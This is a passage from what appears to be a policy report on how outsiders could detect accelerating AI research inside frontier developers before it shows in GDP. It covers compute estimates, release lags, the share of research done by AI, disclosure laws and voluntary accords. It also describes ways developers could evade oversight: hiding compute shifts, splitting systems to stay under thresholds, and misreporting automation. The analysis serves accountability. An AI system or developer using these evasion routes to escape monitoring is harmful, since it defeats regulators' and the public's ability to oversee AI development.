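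The result also depends on which imports are subtracted. TD Securities, Knightley and Econbrowser all include semiconductors, many of which go into cars, phones or goods for export. Soto and colleagues subtract only net imports of computers and their parts, and they reduce that figure to allow for goods that households buy.

Official data may omit some of AI's contribution to the economy. Fortune (2025) describes a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added $160 billion to the American economy since 2022, of which measured GDP included only $45 billion. Carpinelli and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for such a gap. Statisticians may mistake some AI servers for intermediate inputs, and they may miss some of the American income from chips that American companies design and foreign factories make.

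The results from Soto and colleagues and from Carpinelli and colleagues are the most useful because both show the effect of imports. Together they cover the five quarters from the start of 2025, and the average contribution after subtracting imports is about 0.4 points. The figure is rough because their definitions differ, but it makes AI investment an important source of American growth, though not the main one. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* also rejects the idea that the contribution was zero.

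A contribution in this sense differs from the growth that AI caused, because without the boom some of the same builders and electricians would have worked on other projects. Business investment outside technology fell year on year for six consecutive quarters up to early 2026, and Knightley thinks technology spending has displaced it.

Total data-centre spending is a better guide to internal research than spending net of imports. A server made in Mexico can run as many experiments as one made in Texas, although it adds much less to American GDP.

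### What the spending cannot show

Capital spending doesn't show who uses the chips or what for. Cloud companies run ordinary websites and databases as well as AI, and Carpinelli and colleagues think these older services probably still bring in most of their cloud revenue. Much AI computing is also unrelated to frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five best-equipped developers had at the end of 2025.

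| User | Estimated compute, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million |
| Meta's frontier division | Probably less than OpenAI |
| All working AI chips in the world | 12–16 million |

Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, and the world total depends on how long companies take to install the chips they buy.

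If the five developers used 45% of the world's AI compute and put 60% of their share into research, frontier research would use 27% of the world total. They could stop serving customers and move the remaining 18% to research without anyone buying a chip. This would be the purest form of the strong version of the scenario, and it would not appear in the investment figures.

A developer can also increase its compute by renting chips that somebody else has been using. When Anthropic took over SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in 2026, it gained compute without adding to the world's total. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Total capital spending therefore understates how quickly a leading developer's compute is growing, at least until the leading developers use most of the world's chips.

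### More chips or better software

If AI progress needs ever more chips, a takeoff has to come with an investment boom. In Epoch AI's illustration, global spending on AI hardware eventually has to more than double each year to keep the leading developers' compute growing at its recent pace. Doubling each year would take spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2 trillion in 2028, $4 trillion in 2029 and $8 trillion in 2030. The increases alone would add roughly one, two and then three percentage points to world growth.

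World growth in 2030 would then be about twice its present rate, even before counting anything the AI produced. That is far below the 19% a year that Christiano's "slow" takeoff implies, but the increase would still be obvious. Epoch AI thinks such spending would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically.

If progress comes mainly from better software, investment need not rise. The thousandfold improvement in Eth and Davidson's model, for example, happens on a fixed stock of chips. How far this is possible depends on whether experiments need more compute, which is disputed.

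Recent data show that AI work can grow much faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. It also reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The computing power of chips sold worldwide doubles about every nine months. If both trends lasted for nine months, the researchers' use would rise about 500-fold while the computing power of chips sold doubled.

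The growth in agent use at OpenAI is direct evidence that a developer's internal use of AI can rise very quickly without a matching rise in investment. It doesn't prove that research is going faster, since some of the extra work may be worth little. Agent use also can't keep growing at that rate for long, because the agents would soon need more chips than the company has.

Better software makes chips more valuable, so companies would want to buy more of them, and investment would probably rise over a few years. Over a few months, however, factories and builders can't respond much, especially when they are already behind schedule. During a software-driven takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, capital spending would mostly reflect orders placed before the takeoff began, so the figures would show a continuation of the existing boom.

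An investment boom can also happen without a takeoff. Goldman Sachs notes that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2–5% of GDP, and that AI spending is within that range. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, American railway investment reached 2.6% of GDP in 1854. The railways changed the economy over decades but did not double output within a year. Companies may also be building more data centres than they will need. High data-centre spending therefore shows that companies expect AI to be very valuable and gives developers the means for a takeoff, but it is weak evidence that one has begun.

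The acceleration METR found at Anthropic fits neither case neatly. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which suggests that better software was responsible, but Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed either.

### Power use, chip sales and rental prices

Unlike capital spending, electricity use shows whether chips are running, so Korinek and McKelvey could use it to estimate computing that no company sells. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If it published its actual electricity use every month, outsiders could compare that with its sales. A developer that lost customers would use less power if it left its chips idle, so if its sales fell but its power use did not, it would probably have moved the chips to research.

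Chip sales indicate the quantity of computing power better than spending does, because the price of computing changes. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Sales data also cover the whole world, so they avoid the problem of imports. Their weakness is timing, since chips can take months to go from sale to use.

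Chip rental prices respond fastest. A developer that suddenly found research much more valuable would bid for chips that were already running, and the price could rise long before anyone finished a new data centre. But higher demand from customers or a shortage of parts would have the same effect. Soto and colleagues suggest following South Korean export prices for memory, because two Korean companies supply about 70% of the main type. If rents rose sharply while memory and other parts stayed cheap, strong demand for computing would be the more likely cause.

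The table compares what these measures would show if a developer's research accelerated for each of three reasons.

| Measure | More chips | Better software on the same chips | Chips moved from customers to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Rises | Need not rise | Need not rise |
| Chip sales | Rise | Need not rise | Need not rise |
| Power use | Rises | About the same | About the same |
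| Rental prices | Rise if supply is short | Rise if each chip becomes more valuable | Rise if customers look for computing elsewhere |
| Developer's sales for each unit of power | Fall if the new chips do only research | No clear pattern | Fall |

The last row is the only one that could reliably show chips being moved from serving customers to research, but outsiders rarely have the data for it. The closest published figure is Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spends on compute, which fell in the third quarter of 2026. The company attributed the fall mainly to expensive short-term compute. Measuring compute by power instead of dollars would have removed the effect of those prices and shown any shift towards research more clearly.

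## Signs of internal progress outside the economic statistics

Developers have better evidence of their own progress than statistical agencies could collect. They know when staff first used a model, how many chips its copies run on and how it scores on tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines 14 measures for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Charnock and colleagues list what a developer should disclose about the models it uses internally. The table covers the five signs that would help most if progress did not show up in GDP or revenue.

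| Sign | Who can observe it directly | When outsiders usually learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first internal use to release | The developer | At release, or weeks after internal use begins |
| Share of research work done by AI | The developer | About a month later at best |
| Compute used by internal agents | The developer | Rarely, and then only from rough estimates of spending |
| Ability of the best unreleased model | The developer and any evaluators it admits | Weeks or months after the tests, often with parts redacted |
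| Rate of software progress | The developer and any evaluators it admits | Months later, mostly from released models |

### Time between internal use and release

The gap between a model's first internal use and its public release isn't known until the model goes on sale, so an average gap leaves out models a developer is still holding back. On 1 May 2026, such an average would have excluded Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using for 66 days. A better measure is how long a developer has had a model that is better than everything it sells to the public. This number rises daily until customers get something as good, so a developer could not keep it low by withholding models.

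The starting date is also uncertain. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer can split an internal model into several variants, and that staff may go from trying a model to relying on it without a clear deployment date. A developer could shorten the reported gap by weeks by counting only from the finished version. A long gap may also have nothing to do with research, as with the models that developers held back in 2026 because of misuse.

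### The share of research done by AI

In September 2026, Anthropic published a rating that Claude had led 26% of its research and development in August. Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to check such a rating. Software could record how researchers spend their time, and a shift from writing code to directing AI and reviewing its output would be strong evidence of automation. A company could also list what AI may do without human approval, such as starting a training run, but the list can mislead if managers readily grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them.

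Another measure is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes on compute. It should rise as AI replaces staff. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on everything other than compute. The capital share was therefore 59% if all of the $2.9 billion went on research, and higher if only some of it did. But a 30% rise in chip rents would lift a 59% share to 65% even if AI did no more of the work.

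Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers at an AI company from sites such as LinkedIn. A fall would suggest automation, but the number could stay high or even rise until quite late in the process of automation, because as long as a project still needs some human judgement, AI that does everything else makes each researcher more valuable.

When AI already does most of the work, a small rise in its share can also bring a large gain in speed. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work, and AI's own working time is negligible. If AI takes over 90 of those hours, people can finish the project ten times as fast. If it then takes over nine of the remaining ten, its share rises only from 90% to 99%, but people can finish a hundred times as fast as they could without AI, provided experiments don't slow the project down.

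### Compute for internal agents

Chan and colleagues propose dividing a developer's compute among training (in several stages), evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. They suggest comparing internal inference with inference for customers, because both grow when a company grows. Suppose a developer uses 10 units of compute for its own agents and 40 for customers. If both uses double, the ratio is still one to four. If the developer instead grows to 40 units for its own agents and 60 for customers, the ratio is two to three, and its own agents are using a larger share of the inference compute.

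A more efficient model can hide such a shift. If engineers halve the compute an agent needs for each task, agents can do the same work on half the chips. Companies may also classify the same job differently. One might count an agent that writes synthetic data as internal inference, while another counts it as part of training.

Developers probably track their compute closely, since they plan large training runs months ahead. Outsiders have to work from spending, which doesn't separate compute used for agents from compute used for experiments. Even a quarterly report could soon be out of date, because OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month, and at that rate it would grow eightfold between reports.

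### The best unreleased model

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it helps with the developer's AI research, its training data, its safety tests or the systems it needs to build and run AI, even if customers can buy the same model. They want developers to describe how much these models' abilities differ from those of public models, and to publish scores on a few tests related to AI research, including RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts at research engineering.

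Benchmark scores are much less informative near the top of the scale. If a public model scores 95% and an unreleased one scores 98%, the test can't show whether the second is slightly better or several generations ahead. Scores can also be too high if the questions were in the training data, or too low if the testers gave the model poor tools or too little compute.

Evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal deployment across several companies. This is good evidence that outside testing is practical, but any of the four could refuse next time. Without access, outsiders have to rely on leaks and on results that companies choose to publish, such as OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts in October.

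### The rate of software progress

The usual measure here is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Chan and colleagues note that this doesn't measure the highest level of performance developers can reach. The compute needed to score 50% on a test could fall every year while the best score stayed at 75%.

Gains from adding chips can also be mistaken for gains from better software. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much compute. A developer could therefore gain efficiency by building larger models with a method it already had.

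The most serious problem for outsiders is that they can usually measure only released models. If a developer stopped releasing its best models, public estimates of its progress would level off, even if its research were accelerating. METR avoided this problem at Anthropic by using internal scores.

### Regular reports

Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's internal use changes significantly. They would give priority to four questions:

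- What worrying behaviour does the developer look for in its internal models, and how will it respond?
- How do the models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the system that trains frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The second question is the most useful for detecting a hidden takeoff. The fourth would also help, because a falling share of human review suggests that AI is working with less supervision. Questions about compute are on the longer list but not among these four, because the answers are more sensitive. If software progress were ten times as fast as normal during a takeoff, each 90-day report would cover two and a half years of ordinary progress. A good definition of "significant change" would therefore matter more than the regular schedule, and Charnock and colleagues leave that definition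 to later work.

### What the law requires

Of the American and European rules that Kwon and Casper compared in January 2026, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the most explicit about AI companies' internal use of their models. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must review its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" in-house and give the state a confidential summary of its assessments every quarter. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

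Neither law defines "extensively". The quarterly summaries don't have to contain test data, and neither law provides for anyone to verify them. The summaries also concern catastrophic risk, so a developer could probably comply without telling the state how fast its research was going. The developer decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. If it assesses a model in January and retrains it every day in February, the model could be much more capable by March without any single change having counted as large enough to disclose.

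Employees could fill some of these gaps, but SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to people responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An ordinary researcher who noticed that agents had taken over most of a team's work might not be covered.

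Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. California still has important choices to make in applying the law, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be. The report adds that the state will need to respond separately to recursive self-improvement.

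According to Pistillo, it is an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers a model that never goes on sale. The Act applies to an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", but mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Recital 97, an introductory passage of the Act, may close that gap by treating a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model with tools and access to a company's computers is arguably such a system.

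A developer could answer that the Act exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research, and also exempts research and testing done before a product is put into service. Kwon and Casper think neither exemption should protect a company that uses AI to speed up the development of commercial models. Their reading is plausible because the purpose of that work is to make a product.

Even if the Act applies, regulators might learn little about a withheld model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a detailed report when a developer places a model on the market, and the report must cover the model's use in developing other models. For a model that stays in-house, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. The EU would learn most in the unmeasured version of the scenario, where models go on sale promptly.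 The detailed reports would be delayed in the lagged version and might never come in the strong version.

### Changes in late 2026

California published recommendations on 18 November that would go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes mandatory independent checks during training and development and after release. The state would also get information about automated AI research and the power to cap recursive self-improvement. These proposals are not law, but Governor Newsom has already signed two related bills, SB 813 on independent organisations that assess AI models and AB 1405 on a state register of AI auditors.

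The federal government has relied on promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI made voluntary commitments in a White House accord on 29 September, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord gave no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed on some.

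| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor and say when its technical safety controls will be ready |
| End of January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards for those controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors check that it is complying |

The auditors have no deadline, and none of the five commitments requires a company to publish anything about what its unreleased models can do. An auditor with access to test scores and records of compute use could still observe every sign discussed here. How much the public learned would depend on the auditor's contract.

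### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Cost is probably the weakest objection to reporting. Companies already separate compute spending from staff pay in their accounts and test their models regularly. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a developer has to list its internal models, but they did not estimate the amount. Later reports could reuse material from the quarterly summaries that California requires.

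Trade secrecy is a more serious concern. Figures on compute could reveal a developer's research strategy or a training run competitors didn't know about. They could also make the race worse, because a company that saw a rival moving chips into internal research might do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators or evaluators in confidence. This protects the developer, but the public gets no warning unless someone who has seen the details is allowed to give one.

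Chan and colleagues suggest industry-wide totals as a compromise, but these could hide the most important case, in which one developer pulls ahead. Suppose five developers with equal compute each use 10% of it for internal agents, and one of them raises its share to 60%. The industry average rises to 20%, the same as if all five had raised their shares to 20%.

Companies could manipulate the measures in either direction. A developer that feared government intervention could understate how much of its research AI does, while one trying to impress investors could overstate it. Nobody could correct the figures for bias without knowing which motive was stronger. Any fixed threshold also gives a developer a reason to stay just below it, for example by dividing one large internal system into several smaller ones.

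Charnock and colleagues reply that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since their statements create a written record that regulators can later use against them. This deterrent may work at an ordinary pace of progress, but in a takeoff lasting less than a year the correction could come too late. Outside evaluators who collect the data themselves would be a better safeguard. Kwon and Casper also discuss imposing requirements on a developer once its model's total inference passes a threshold. Such a threshold would be harder to game than a judgement about "extensive" use, but it could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

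Measures are harder to manipulate when several are used together. If a developer described its agents as minor assistants while they used a third of its compute, it would have to explain the discrepancy. Nearly all of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency, though they disagreed about whether governments should set firm limits on AI research automation.

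### Signs that would move before GDP

The table gives the likely pattern in each version of the scenario, assuming that AI research is accelerating.

| Sign | Strong version | Lagged version | Unmeasured version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the developer has had a better model than any on sale | Keeps growing | Grows, then falls at each release | Stays short |
| Internal agents' compute compared with customers' | Rises steeply | May rise | Need not change |
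| Lead of the best unreleased model over public ones | Keeps widening | Widens between releases | Stays small |
| Share of research done by AI | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Software progress, measured from public models | Slows or stops | Speeds up after a delay | Speeds up promptly |

In the strong version, the developer would probably first shift compute to research, because it can reassign chips within days. Faster software progress and a wider lead would follow, but only insiders and evaluators with access could see them. The first sign visible to everyone might be a long period without a better public model, though that could also mean research had stalled. If the developer's power use held steady while its sales fell, a shift of compute to research would be the more likely explanation.

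In the lagged version, outsiders would get firm evidence at each release, when they could test the new model and read in its system card how long staff had been using it. If the improvement from one model to the next grew while the delay before release stayed the same, the developer's internal lead would be growing too. This evidence should arrive well before any large change in GDP, because businesses would still need time to adopt each model.

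Outsiders could detect the unmeasured version without access to a developer's secrets. Tests of public models would show the improvement almost at once, and a separate statistical account for AI, like Korinek and McKelvey's, could show how much of it customers were buying. In the other two versions, the earliest signs are in records that only the developer keeps, and no American or European law yet clearly requires the developer to disclose them.
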